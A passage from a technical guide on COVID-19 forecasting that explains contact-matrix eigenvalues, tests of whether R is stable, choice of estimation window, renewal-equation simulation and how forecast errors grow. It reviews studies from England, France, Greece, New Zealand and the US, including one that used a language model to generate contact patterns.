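R rises much more than that, because infections become concentrated in children, who now have the most contacts. Together, 100 infected children and 100 infected adults have 100 × 10 + 100 × 1 = 1,100 daily contacts with children and 100 × 4 + 100 × 7 = 1,100 with adults. If every contact is equally likely to transmit infection, the next generation of infections is again half children and half adults, and the average infected person has 11 contacts a day. An epidemic that starts with a different mix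 moves towards an even split within a few generations.

The 11 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the factor by which infections multiply once their mix has settled, before accounting for the chance of infection. For two groups it is

½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)],

where a and d are the contacts within each group, and b and c are the contacts between them. With schools closed this gives ½ × (11 + √25) = 8, and with schools open ½ × (17 + √25) = 11. The new R follows from the ratio:

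new R = old R × (new eigenvalue ÷ old eigenvalue) = 0.88 × 11 ÷ 8 = 1.21.

Scaling R by the average number of contacts instead would give 1.01, or an epidemic that hardly changes.

Jarvis and colleagues made this calculation in the first week of the UK's lockdown. The eigenvalue had fallen to 24 per cent of its POLYMOD value, so they estimated that R had fallen from 2.6 to 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.37 to 0.89. They assumed that people's contacts before the pandemic resembled those of 2005–06, that neither the chance of infection per contact nor the infectious period had changed, and that all ages were equally susceptible and infectious. The first survey included no children, so they filled in children's contacts from POLYMOD, leaving out contacts at school. *Impact of tiered measures on social contact and mixing patterns* applied the same formula to Italy's regional restrictions.

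Whether R passes 1 can depend on the assumption about age. If children in the example are half as likely as adults to catch the infection from a contact, reopening schools raises the eigenvalue by only 5 per cent and R reaches 0.92. Gimma and colleagues' estimates from real contacts, which do not allow for immunity, are also sensitive to this assumption. When schools reopened in September 2020, contacts implied an R 3.17 times its level in the first lockdown if all ages were assumed to be alike, but 2.12 times that level with age-specific estimates for COVID-19.

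### Contact data in forecasts for England

A good estimate of present contacts doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Munday and colleagues tested whether it did by forecasting infections in seven age groups and reported cases in eight. They made forecasts one to four weeks ahead from 29 dates between October 2020 and November 2021. Each time, they fitted their models to the previous eight weeks and assumed contacts would stay at their level in the week of the forecast.

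They compared four versions of a renewal-equation model. One used the CoMix matrices, one used the pre-pandemic POLYMOD matrix, one estimated mixing between age groups from the epidemic data alone, and one had no transmission between age groups. They also included two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and another that extended the growth of the last two weeks. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. They then divided each score by that of the model with no transmission between age groups, so a value below 1 means a better forecast than that model's. These are the scores at four weeks.

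| Forecast | Infections | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| CoMix contacts | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| POLYMOD contacts | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| No mixing between ages | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No change from today | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For infections, the CoMix model performed best from two weeks onwards. At one week it scored 1.05, slightly worse than a model with no mixing. For reported cases, contact data never gave a clear advantage, and at one week the CoMix model scored 1.53. One likely reason is that the share of infections that tests detected varied by age and over time, so reported cases did not follow the pattern expected from contact data. The infection forecasts also used antibody data, which the case forecasts lacked.

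The infection result comes from an idealised test. Munday and colleagues estimated infections from a national survey that swabbed households whether or not anyone was ill, and the data they used would not have been public on the forecast dates. They also used final case counts, without the gaps a forecaster would have faced at the time.

Contact data helped most from late December 2020 to early March 2021, a period covering Christmas and the third lockdown. This was the only period when the CoMix model gave the best infection forecasts at every horizon, and more than 80 per cent of outcomes fell inside its 90 per cent intervals. People's contacts stayed much the same, so the assumption that they would not change was roughly true. In the spring and summer, as England reopened, CoMix still beat the other three versions at horizons of two weeks or more, but a forecast of no change in infections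 was better than all four. All four models had very poor coverage during the second lockdown and the weeks after it.

Accounting for mixing between age groups improved the infection forecasts most for young children and older adults, who often catch the virus from other age groups. It made less difference for people aged 16 to 34, who mostly infected one another.

### Holding contacts fixed, following policy or letting people respond

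For the first week or two, forecasters can usually assume that contact rates will stay as they are. For later weeks, they can change the contact rate in the model on the date an announced policy takes effect, using the change seen the last time a similar policy was introduced as a guide.

Contact rates after one lockdown may be a poor guide to those after the next. When England eased its first lockdown in June and July 2020, adults under 60 had only 4 per cent more contacts than during it, according to Gimma and colleagues. In August, when the government subsidised restaurant meals, their contacts reached 59 per cent above the lockdown level. After the second lockdown ended in December, contacts rose by about a fifth in less than three weeks, although regional restrictions remained. A forecast that assumed a repeat of June would have greatly underestimated this rise. The lockdowns themselves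 also differed, because schools closed in the first but stayed open in the second, when school-age children had 2.8 times as many contacts.

People can also change their behavior before a policy starts. In Connecticut, close contact fell about a week before the stay-at-home order of 23 March 2020. Crawford and colleagues suggest that news from New York, school closures and the expectation of an order may have caused the drop.

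A model can also let contacts depend on the epidemic. Fear makes people cut back on contacts when admissions rise, which slows growth, but people relax when admissions fall, which can end a stable decline. Suppose that for every 100 fewer weekly admissions, people in the region add a quarter of a contact a day. Contacts then rise from 8 towards 9.1 as weekly admissions fall from 1,000 towards about 560, where R reaches 1 and the decline stops. Ignoring the delay before admission, weekly admissions are about 680 after four weeks. The status-quo forecast, which holds contacts at 8, gives 490, which is too low even though no policy, season or variant has changed.

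How strongly people respond to an epidemic is hard to measure. In mid-August 2020, English adults under 60 who thought COVID-19 would be serious for them averaged 4.6 contacts a day, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. This fits the idea that fear reduces contacts. But people who thought they were likely to catch the virus had more contacts than others, perhaps because they knew their jobs exposed them. Comparing individuals in one week also doesn't show how the same people will behave when hospital admissions double.

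People may also tire of restrictions after a few months and start meeting again, even if admissions are level or rising. A model in which contacts depend only on admissions will not capture this change, but forecasters may first see it in a contact survey.

A published forecast can also change the behaviour it assumes. People may stay at home after an alarming forecast, or feel safe to go out more if they expect admissions to halve. A contact survey after publication can show that contacts changed, but it can't easily separate the effect of the forecast from that of the news or the weather.

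It is usually more practical to publish a forecast with the trend in contact rates it assumes, and to keep measuring contacts, than to look for a projection that would still be right after people had reacted to it. A forecaster could in principle look for such a projection, but would need to know how many people will see the forecast, how many will believe it and what they will then do.

### Two 2026 models of changing behaviour

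Modellers have written many equations for these responses but seldom tested them as forecasts. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, cite a review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Only 25 per cent of the reviewed studies compared forecasts with data. Their own study and another from 2026 do so, but the researchers built their models already knowing how the epidemics had turned out.

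The other study, *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026), used an AI language model to predict future contacts in France. The researchers started with contact diaries from before the pandemic. For each diary, they gave the language model the person's details, the restrictions in force and the state of the epidemic, and it selected which of the recorded contacts the person would keep. They combined the results into a contact matrix for four age groups and used it in a transmission model to project the next week's hospital admissions. They then fed the projected admissions back into the language model to generate contacts for the week after.

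The four-week forecasts started in 13 consecutive weeks, from 14 September to 7 December 2020, around France's second national lockdown. The language model, GPT-4o mini, received no information about later policy changes, so each forecast kept the restrictions in place at its start. One comparison forecast used the same transmission model with a contact matrix based on mobility data, held fixed at its latest value. Three others used standard statistical methods that extrapolate from past admissions.

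The average weighted interval score was 1,298 with the language model, 2,443 with mobility data and between 3,047 and 4,148 for the statistical methods. At one week, the language model scored 782, about the same as the best statistical method at 781. From two to four weeks, its score was about half that of the mobility version. Its 95 per cent intervals contained 96 per cent of outcomes, compared with 71 to 83 per cent for the other methods.

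The largest errors came from forecasts starting in the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before the lockdown. Projected contacts were 51 and 38 per cent above the level that the language model generated when later given the actual policies and epidemic data. In a second test, Mao and colleagues supplied the real sequence of policies in advance but withheld future admissions. The average error was 2.8 per cent at one week and 21.7 per cent at four weeks. Because this test was conditional on policy, its results are not comparable with those of a forecaster who had to guess when a lockdown would start.

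It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the language model itself. The mobility version could not change its contacts after the start date, and the study did not test a simple rule such as "contacts fall when admissions rise". The 13 forecasts also overlap and cover a single wave in one country. Nobody checked the generated contacts against a survey from the same months, and three language models gave averages from 4.0 to 5.8 contacts a day for the second lockdown.

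GPT-4o mini may also have learned about France's epidemic from its training data. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease to reduce this risk. The results stayed similar when they removed more clues or named the episode in the prompt. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results would also stay similar if the model had recognised the episode all along. Mao and colleagues accept that only a test on a new epidemic could settle the question.

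Hong and colleagues took a more traditional approach. An SEIR model moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. In their version, the transmission rate is a seasonal rate multiplied by (1 − x), where x is the share of people who keep their distance. That share changes according to

daily change in x = x × (1 − x) × (benefit of distancing − benefit of not distancing).

The benefits depend on how common infection is and on how many other people are distancing. The researchers could not observe these benefits, so they inferred them from hospital data for Arizona, California, Colorado and Texas in the first year of the pandemic, giving recent days more weight. They compared their forecasts with those of a seasonal SEIR model without the behavioural part. The table shows the difference in median error when both models forecast from 120 days of data.

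| State | 60 days ahead | 90 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 56% lower | 42% lower |
| California | 47% lower | 31% lower |
| Texas | 34% lower | 50% lower |
| Colorado | 5% lower | 6% higher |

In the first three states, the standard model predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave. In Colorado, seasonal change alone was enough to produce the next wave, so behaviour added little. The gains are large, but the standard model is easy to beat because it assumes that nobody distances. Hong and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with an assumption of no change, which did well in England. They also estimated each day's infections using hospital data from about nine days later, so a forecaster in 2020 would have had to work with older estimates.

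The inferred behaviour also depended on how many days of data the model was fitted to. With 90 days, the model for California implied a single large peak, because people had too little reason to keep distancing. With 120 days, it implied repeated waves that gradually shrink. The type of behaviour changed in Texas and Arizona too, and stayed the same only in Colorado. A forecaster refitting the model each month could therefore reach different conclusions about how people respond.

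## Testing whether the trend is stable

Most forecasters extend the recent trend in transmission instead of modelling how people will respond. This only makes sense if there is a trend. In the region with 1,000 weekly admissions, an R of 0.88 in a single week could be due to chance. Four weeks at about 0.88 would be better evidence of a trend, but how much better depends on the precision of each estimate and on what the forecaster's software assumes about R.

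### Constant R or steady change

A stable trend can mean that R stays at one value, or that it changes by about the same amount each week. Suppose R in the region was 0.79, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88 in the past four weeks. If it stays at 0.88, weekly admissions would fall from 1,000 to about 490 in four weeks. If it keeps rising by 0.03 a week, they would fall to about 770. Both figures ignore the delay before admission. Either assumption could be described as "if the present trend continues", so a forecast that uses the phrase should also state the values of R it assumes.

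R can't keep changing at a steady rate for long. If it rose by 0.03 a week, it would reach 1.48 after 20 weeks, and people or governments would probably react well before then. Assuming the trend will continue for two or three weeks is easier to defend, especially if the forecaster knows its cause, such as offices reopening gradually.

Software for estimating R already assumes one of the two meanings of "stable". *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number* (Steyn and Parag, 2025) describes the assumptions of two popular packages, EpiEstim and EpiFilter. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) compares several others with its own method, ConvRt. Some analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of recent counts instead of estimating R. *Combining digital data streams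 and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) uses this approach to find rising trends.

| Method | Assumption | Meaning of "stable" |
|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | R is the same on every day of a recent window, often a week | Constant R |
| EpiFilter | R drifts at random, with rises and falls equally likely | Constant R, with growing uncertainty |
| Line through log counts | The growth rate is the same throughout a short window | Constant R |
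| EpiNow2 | The logarithm of R follows a smooth random curve | Depends on the settings |
| ConvRt | R follows a smooth curve that ends in a straight line | Steady change, pulled towards constant R |

### Combining the weeks that agree

In 2020 a team led from Imperial College London forecast COVID-19 deaths every week for dozens of countries. To forecast one week ahead, they assumed that R would stay at its latest value. They wanted something steadier for four-week forecasts, and *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (Bhatia, Parag and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule they developed. The rule uses the 95 per cent credible interval of R, which contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right.

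1. Estimate R and its interval for the current week.
2. Go back one week at a time for as long as the earlier week's interval overlaps the current one. Stop at the first week that doesn't overlap.
3. Draw values of R at random from the weeks that remain, choosing the week k weeks ago with a probability proportional to e^(−βk), so that recent weeks count most.
4. Each week, reset β to the value that gives the smallest error in predicting the week just ended.

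Here is an invented example with β at 0.5.

| Weeks ago | R (95% interval) | Overlaps current week? | e^(−0.5k) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 (0.84–1.00) | | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 (0.82–0.98) | Yes | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.20 (1.10–1.30) | No | | 0 |

The weights are the values in the fourth column divided by their sum, 1.97. The combined R is 0.51 × 0.92 + 0.31 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.90, or about 0.93. If β were 2, the current week would get 87 per cent of the weight, so the earlier weeks would have little effect on the combined R.

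Pooling the data from the three weeks would give a narrower interval than drawing values from each week, because it assumes that R was the same throughout. Drawing gives an interval of about 0.84 to 1.01, slightly wider than any single week's. A long run of similar weeks therefore makes the centre of the forecast more stable without narrowing its interval, which seems right for weeks that nobody has observed.

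Bhatia and colleagues then lowered R as immunity built up. They divided R by the share of people susceptible today and multiplied the result by the share expected to be susceptible on each later day. If 55 per cent of people are susceptible now and 54 per cent will be in four weeks, an R of 0.93 falls to 0.91.

### Results in 81 countries

The evaluation covers forecasts from March to November 2020. The team worked mainly from deaths because testing varied too much between countries to compare case counts. *Supplementary Information for Global predictions of short- to medium-term COVID-19 transmission trends* (2021) describes the three simple models they combined. One estimated R from the last ten days, another used a window whose length was set by past prediction error, and the third compared deaths with earlier cases.

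| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Observations inside the 50% interval | 56.3% | 45.6% |
| Mean relative error | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Weeks with an error smaller than the observed deaths | 91.1% | 66.0% |
| Weeks with the epidemic phase exactly right | 41.7% | 28.9% |

Coverage remained good at four weeks, only slightly below the intended 50 per cent, but the mean relative error was 2.6, meaning that the average forecast missed by 2.6 times the observed number of deaths. A few very large misses account for much of this, as the standard deviation of 28.3 indicates. Many came early in 2020, when the model predicted huge numbers of deaths in some countries just as governments were imposing lockdowns. But in a third of all weeks, the four-week error exceeded the number of deaths that occurred, making the forecasts too inaccurate for ordering ventilators.

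The last row of the table compares the phase the forecast implied with the phase the team assigned once the data had arrived. Of the six phases, an epidemic was "definitely growing" if the probability that R was below 1 was under 5 per cent, and "likely growing" if it was between 5 and 25 per cent. Two matching phases covered decline. Between growth and decline, an epidemic was "likely stable" if the 95 per cent interval for R was less than 0.5 wide, and "indeterminate" otherwise. This definition of stable is generous, since an interval from 0.76 to 1.24 qualifies. With five-day generations, an R near the bottom of that interval would cut weekly admissions by almost four fifths in four weeks, while an R near the top would more than triple them.

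When the forecast phase was wrong, it was usually a less certain one, such as "likely growing" instead of "definitely growing". The forecast had the opposite direction in 14.8 per cent of the misclassified weeks. A 2021 draft of the study reported far better results, with the right phase four weeks ahead on 84.9 per cent of days and no forecasts in the opposite direction. The draft counted days instead of weeks and had no "likely stable" phase, but these differences seem too small to explain the drop. Bhatia and colleagues still describe the forecast and later phases as largely in agreement, which is reasonable for the direction of the epidemic but not for the phase itself.

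They also compared their one-week forecasts of deaths with a simple average of the last ten days, carried forward unchanged. Their model was more accurate in about three quarters of weeks when the epidemic was definitely growing or definitely shrinking. The average was more accurate in 69 per cent of "likely growing" weeks and 75 per cent of "indeterminate" ones, so extending the trend was better than assuming no change only when the trend was clear. The main paper has no similar comparison at four weeks, or with a forecast that used only the latest R, so it is hard to tell how much the overlap rule contributed.

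### When ignorance looks like stability

If two intervals overlap, the data may be too sparse to distinguish the two weeks. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (Parag and Donnelly, 2022) shows that when R is estimated from the renewal equation, the variance of the estimate is at least R divided by the total infectiousness of past infections. Suppose that R rises from 0.80 to 1.10 in two places where laboratories detect every infection. Total infectiousness is equivalent to 1,000 infections a week in one place and 20 in the other.

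| | 1,000 infections a week | 20 infections a week |
|---|---|---|
| Last week, R = 0.80 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.46–1.24 |
| This week, R = 1.10 | 1.04–1.17 | 0.69–1.61 |
| Do the intervals overlap? | No | Yes |

In the larger place, the rule correctly discards last week. In the smaller one, it combines a shrinking week with a growing one and gives an R of about 0.99. The combined interval is very wide, so the forecast is not falsely precise. However, the number of weeks that pass the overlap test is not evidence of stability.

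The results from 81 countries probably understate this problem. Bhatia and colleagues made forecasts only for countries with at least 100 deaths in total and at least ten in each of the previous two weeks, and they excluded 53 countries with highly variable counts from the evaluation.

The overlap test is lenient even with plenty of data. If each interval extends 0.08 either side of its estimate, two weeks must differ by more than 0.16 for their intervals not to overlap, while an ordinary test of the difference would detect about 0.11. The overlap test can therefore miss slow change. If R had risen by 0.03 a week for several weeks to reach 0.88, the rule would accept the five previous weeks and, with β at 0.5, combine them into an R of about 0.84. Projected admissions after four weeks would then be about 380, compared with 490 if R were held at its latest value and 770 if the rise were extended.

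A better test starts from the size of change that would matter. In the region's four-week forecast, a rise in R of about 7 per cent would bring admissions to the top of the interval. The forecaster can therefore calculate the probability that R has changed by less than 7 per cent since, say, three weeks ago. This is called an equivalence test. Suppose R is estimated at 0.88 for both dates. The probability is about 86 per cent if each estimate is based on 1,000 infections a week, but only about 16 per cent if each is based on 20, although both cases would pass the overlap test.

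The region would need about 1,800 infections a week to raise the probability to 95 per cent, and more in practice because reporting adds noise. A shorter forecast is easier to support. At two weeks, a change in R has only about one week to affect admissions, so an equally wide interval could still contain the outcome if R rose by about 23 per cent, and the region would easily pass a test for a rise of that size.

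### Looking for breaks

Forecasters can also search the data for change points, the dates on which the trend broke. *Modeling of Covid-19 Pandemic in Cyprus* (2020) divided the daily case counts into segments and based its forecast on the last one. *Time Series Analysis of COVID-19 Infection Curve* (2020) fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of each country's cumulative cases and deaths. When growth slows gradually, fitting straight lines can produce a series of false breaks. *Bayesian Segmentation Modeling of Epidemic Growth* (2023) reduces this problem by allowing growth to slow within a segment.

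These methods find a break more easily when there are plenty of data on both sides, so they are better at dating a change two months ago than one last week. Other tests run continuously as data arrive. *TWIN* (2025) presents tests designed to detect changes quickly and tries them on laboratory measurements that indicate how much virus patients carried in 2020. If the data are sparse, failing to find a break is weak evidence that the trend is stable, just as overlapping intervals are. When a test does find a recent break, the last segment may contain only a few days of data, which is very little to base a four-week forecast on.

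Forecasters who know when conditions changed can build the break into their model. New Zealand's official modellers did this after the lockdown of 18 August 2021, assuming one value of R before that date and another after it. Officials reported an R below 1 on 29 August. Steyn and Parag later ran four versions of EpiEstim and EpiFilter on the same outbreak, and none showed any sign of decline until 31 August. The official method was faster because it estimated each value of R from more days of data. Its estimates would have been overconfident if the lockdown had taken effect gradually.

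### Choosing the window

The length of the estimation window also affects whether R looks stable. A long window smooths out noise but makes real changes appear later and smaller. If a forecaster estimates R every week from the last two weeks of data, consecutive estimates share half their days, so their intervals will tend to overlap even when R has changed. With the ten-day window that Bhatia and colleagues used in one model, consecutive weekly estimates still share three days.

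In *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, Parag and Donnelly (2020) choose the window that would have best predicted each successive case count so far in the epidemic. For EpiEstim, Steyn and Parag consider every window from 1 to 30 days and weight each by how well it predicts. EpiFilter has no window, so they weight different values of the setting that controls how quickly R can drift. They tested this on simulated epidemics with known R. With EpiEstim's default window, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 8.9 per cent of the time when R rose and fell in waves, and 74.4 per cent when it changed in steps. Weighting the windows raised coverage to 81.1 and 94.4 per cent. EpiEstim's coverage got worse with more cases, because the extra data narrowed its intervals while it still wrongly assumed that R was constant.

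In the New Zealand outbreak, the government announced on 13 September 2021 that restrictions had brought R "consistently below one" and that it would relax them the following week. With weighted settings, both packages had first shown possible growth on 11 September, and their central estimates passed 1 on the day of the announcement. EpiEstim's default estimate did not pass 1 until 30 September. The better smoothing therefore gave an earlier warning that the decline might have ended, but it did not show growth with high confidence until 30 September, only a day before the default settings did.

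Estimates for the most recent days depend heavily on the smoothing settings, because the data contain little information about those days. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on American influenza admissions in the 2023–24 season. EpiNow2's real-time 95 per cent intervals contained its own later estimate 76 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for ConvRt. On 31 December the real-time estimates were 1.1 and 1.0, while the later estimate was about 0.9. These comparisons show how much each method's estimates changed, not how close they were to the true R.

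The recommended check is to repeat the estimate of R with different smoothing settings. For 31 December, some settings produced a steep fall in R and others almost none. Four weeks later, with the overall smoothing that best fitted the data, R was just under 1 however strongly the latest days were smoothed. A forecaster would have had good reason to extend the trend in late January but not in late December. The check is much easier with ConvRt, which fitted a season in 3 seconds, than with EpiNow2, which took 38 minutes.

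### How long the trend held in Greece

Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis (2021), in *On the Transmission Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in a Temperate Climate*, measured how long a constant transmission rate gave accurate projections in Greece in 2020. They fitted a model to 25 days of data, used the best-fitting transmission rate to project the next 30 days, and counted the days until the error passed 10 per cent. Then they moved the window forward and repeated the calculation through the year.

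The horizon was about one week when the epidemic was changing fastest, in March and November. From April to July it was over four weeks. It was generally shorter when the transmission rate was high or varied from day to day.

This is good evidence that no single horizon suits a whole epidemic, but weaker evidence that a forecaster can tell in advance how long a trend will last, because Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis calculated each horizon after the event. Greece went into lockdown in both March and November, so some of those projections failed because the government changed the conditions. They also found an abrupt rise in transmission at the start of July, around the opening of the tourist season, so the long horizon may not have held on every date in that period. A practical test would be to set a rule beforehand, such as extending the forecast only after four weeks with little change, and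 then count how often it worked.

### What has happened since the latest estimate

An estimate of R describes past transmission, even when it is precise and steady. If infected people enter hospital about a week after infection, and the forecaster estimates R from a week of admissions, the latest estimate describes transmission about ten days ago on average. Bhatia and colleagues put the delay from infection to death at about 19 days and used a ten-day window. Their latest R therefore described transmission more than three weeks earlier and would not have reflected even a doubling of contacts since then.

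Late reports can also create a false trend. If hospitals have not yet reported a tenth of the latest week's admissions, R looks about 7 per cent lower than it is, an error as large as the region's whole tolerance. The forecaster has to correct for the missing reports or leave out the latest days, and leaving them out makes the estimate even older.

Some delay in detecting a change in R would remain even if every infection appeared in the data immediately. Parag and Donnelly (2022) simulated epidemics of five diseases with perfect reporting and measured the lag between the date R crossed 1 according to the complete data and the date real-time data showed the crossing. The lag was at least 5 to 10 times longer when R rose above 1 than when it fell below, and was comparable to a generation interval. The main reason is that infections are usually few when an epidemic starts growing again but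 many when governments impose controls.

Suppose schools reopen and R rises to 1.21. A district with total infectiousness equivalent to 20 infections a week would then have about 24 new infections on average. If exactly 24 occur, the probability that R is above 1 is only about 79 per cent. In a region with 1,000 infections a week, the same rise would be unmistakable within a week. Because a long, steady decline leaves few infections, a forecaster would be slowest to notice its end when the trend seems best suited to a long forecast.

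High counts do not help if growth starts in a small part of the population, such as one town, one age group or people infected with a new variant. Suppose a region has two districts with 500 weekly infections each, and R is 0.7 in the first and 1.3 in the second. R for the whole region is 1.0, so total infections hardly change at first. If both values persist and the districts don't mix, after four weeks the first district has about 70 infections a week and the second about 2,170.

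Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026), in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*, found this pattern in the seven provinces of Veneto, in Italy. Around 30 August 2020, R for the whole region was close to 1, but only because infections were falling in the province that had the most. They were rising in most of the others. By 30 November R was near 1 again, and this time the provinces really were stable. The authors propose a second statistic, E, that gives more weight to groups with a higher R:

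E = (sum of the squares of each group's R) ÷ (sum of each group's R).

For the two districts above, E is (0.49 + 1.69) ÷ 2 = 1.09, which signals growth that does not show in the overall R. Taking the highest R of any group would be more sensitive, but with many small groups, one will nearly always be above 1 by chance. E requires separate counts for each group and does not account for infections that pass between groups. It is useful as a warning, but a forecaster should project each group separately instead of putting E into the renewal equation.

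### Publishing a measure of trust

All these checks depend on judgement, and readers of a forecast seldom learn the results. Le, Chang and colleagues, in *Challenges in ensemble infectious disease modelling*, propose publishing a measure of "trustability" beside each ensemble forecast, which combines several models that can all fail together when conditions change. The measure would cover how extreme the predicted change is, how far the forecast depends on one scenario, and whether outside evidence, such as mobility data, genetic sequencing or a planned change in policy, contradicts its assumptions. A separate model could calculate the score, or experts who know about upcoming events could supply it.

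The third part is the most useful for a conditional forecast. If R has been steady for a month but the latest contact survey shows a 20 per cent rise, the forecast should get a low score even if the admissions data look normal. Le and colleagues have not built or tested such a measure. Like a forecast, a score would also need checking, by comparing the errors of high-scoring and low-scoring forecasts. Until somebody does that, a list of the checks that a forecast passed or failed is probably more informative than a single number.

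### Stability checklist

1. **Meaning:** State whether the forecast holds R constant or extends a steady change, and for how many weeks.
2. **Tolerance:** Calculate the largest change in R that the forecast's interval can absorb, and the probability that the recent change was smaller. Overlapping intervals are not enough.
3. **Settings:** Estimate R again with shorter and longer windows and different smoothing. If the direction changes, shorten the forecast or widen its interval.
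4. **Date:** Work out which date the latest R describes, and list the holidays, school openings and policy changes since then.
5. **Groups:** Estimate R separately by area and age where counts allow, and look for any group with sustained growth.
6. **Outside evidence:** Compare the trend with at least one source that does not come from the same counts, such as a contact survey.
7. **Publication:** Print the results of these checks beside the forecast, including the ones it failed.

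## Projecting forward and choosing how many weeks

Once a trend has passed these checks, a forecaster can extend it one day at a time with the renewal equation. The arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet. It is harder to decide how R will change after today and how many weeks ahead the projection will remain useful.

### Running the renewal equation forward

A computer simulates the future thousands of times, with slightly different values each time. One run for the region might go like this:

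1. Draw a value of R at random from the range that the data support, say 0.91 when the central estimate is 0.88.
2. Multiply it by the total infectiousness of past infections. In the earlier example that was 1,130, so the model expects 1,028 new infections today. Draw the simulated number from a Poisson distribution, which describes chance variation in counts. Suppose it is 1,051.
3. Subtract the newly infected people from the susceptible population and lower R in proportion. If 1.1 million people were susceptible, R falls from 0.9100 to 0.9091.
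4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each day up to day 28. Simulated infections join the past ones as soon as they are old enough to cause others.
5. Turn infections into admissions. If 3 per cent of infected people enter hospital, equally on days five to nine after infection, expected admissions are 3 per cent of average daily infections five to nine days earlier. Then add noise for chance and irregular reporting.

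The forecaster then starts again with a new R. After 10,000 runs, the middle result is the median forecast, and the range containing the middle 80 per cent of results is the 80 per cent interval.

Each run has to draw its error in R once and keep it for the whole forecast. Suppose the estimate of R has a standard error of 5 per cent. With one draw per run, a typical forecast error after four weeks is about 32 per cent, because the same error in R compounds over 5.6 generations. If the program draws a new R every day, high and low draws mostly cancel and the typical forecast error falls to about 5 per cent, which makes the interval far too narrow.

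Step 3 makes little difference in the region, but it matters in a large wave. If 55 per cent of people are susceptible and 2 per cent of the population catches the infection each week, R falls by about 15 per cent in four weeks. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) omits this step from its influenza model and therefore applies the model only to the start of California's 2024–25 season. A forecaster who is already extending a falling trend in R needs to know what is causing the fall, because if the cause is growing immunity, applying step 3 as well counts the same effect twice.

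In *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* (2018), Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues tested the basic method in a contest on simulated Ebola outbreaks. They held R constant within each run and forecast four weeks ahead from five dates in each of four outbreaks. One outbreak had long stretches of steady growth and steady decline, and all 20 of its weekly counts fell inside the forecasts' 95 per cent intervals. In the other three, where transmission changed more often, only 47 of 60 counts did.

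The team estimated R from the last two, three or four weeks of data, and chose the window partly by judgement. Of the 80 counts, 34 fell inside the 50 per cent intervals, and up to 50 would have if the team had chosen the best window every time. For one early forecast, the team chose a short window because they saw that safe burials were becoming more common, but a longer window would have given a better forecast.

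### Four paths for R

The simplest path holds R constant. The forecaster can also continue its recent trend, let the trend fade, or let R wander at random. One equation covers all four:

change in R this week = φ × change in R last week + random step.

When φ is 0, R stays constant if there are no random steps and follows a random walk if there are. When φ is 1, the trend continues at full strength, and a value in between makes it fade. NFIDD's *Forecasting models*, a lesson from a training course on infectious disease forecasting, applies the same equation to daily changes in the logarithm of R, which prevents R from becoming negative.

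Suppose again that R in the region has risen by 0.03 a week to 0.88. The table shows weekly admissions, starting from 1,000 and ignoring the delay before admission. The fading trend halves each week, and the random steps have a standard deviation of 3 per cent of R.

| Path | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant R | 700 | 490 | 240 |
| Continued trend | 800 | 770 | 1,150 |
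| Fading trend | 740 | 560 | 330 |
| Random walk (80% interval) | 620–790 | 360–660 | 110–520 |

At two weeks, holding R constant and continuing its trend give similar forecasts. In *Nowcasting and forecasting COVID-19 waves*, Albani, Albani and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of extending the transmission rate in New York City, Chicago, São Paulo state and British Columbia, and report that all gave accurate forecasts over 15 days. By eight weeks, admissions have fallen by three quarters if R is held constant, but are growing again if its trend continues.

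The random walk is centred on the same value as constant R, but its interval widens as the weeks pass, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows why R might change. A fading trend is suitable when R is changing for a reason that will end, such as offices reopening over a month.

NFIDD compares three models on a simulated outbreak that peaked because people became immune. Over 14 days, the random walk overshot the peak. The model with susceptible depletion captured the downturn best, although it still predicted somewhat too many cases, and the fading trend performed between the two. After the peak, all three did about equally well. NFIDD acknowledges that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the reason for the downturn was known in advance. It suggests the fading trend for forecasters who are unsure how many people are still susceptible.

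### How errors grow

If new infections grow at a constant daily rate r, they multiply by exp(r × h) after h days. If the forecast uses r but the true rate is r + d, actual infections will be exp(d × h) times the forecast. An error of 0.02 in the daily growth rate therefore makes the projection wrong by a factor of 1.15 after 7 days and 1.75 after 28.

The growth rate may also be estimated correctly today but drift afterwards. If the true rate rises by c every day, a projection that holds it constant uses a rate that is c × t too low on day t. These shortfalls add up to the area of a triangle, c × h²/2, by day h, so the projection is too low by a factor of exp(c × h²/2). Because h is squared, drift matters little at first but eventually causes more error than a mistake in today's estimate.

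| Days ahead | Mistake of 0.02 | Drift of 0.001 a day | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 14 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 21 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.90 |
| 28 | 1.75 | 1.48 | 2.59 |
| 56 | 3.06 | 4.80 | 14.7 |

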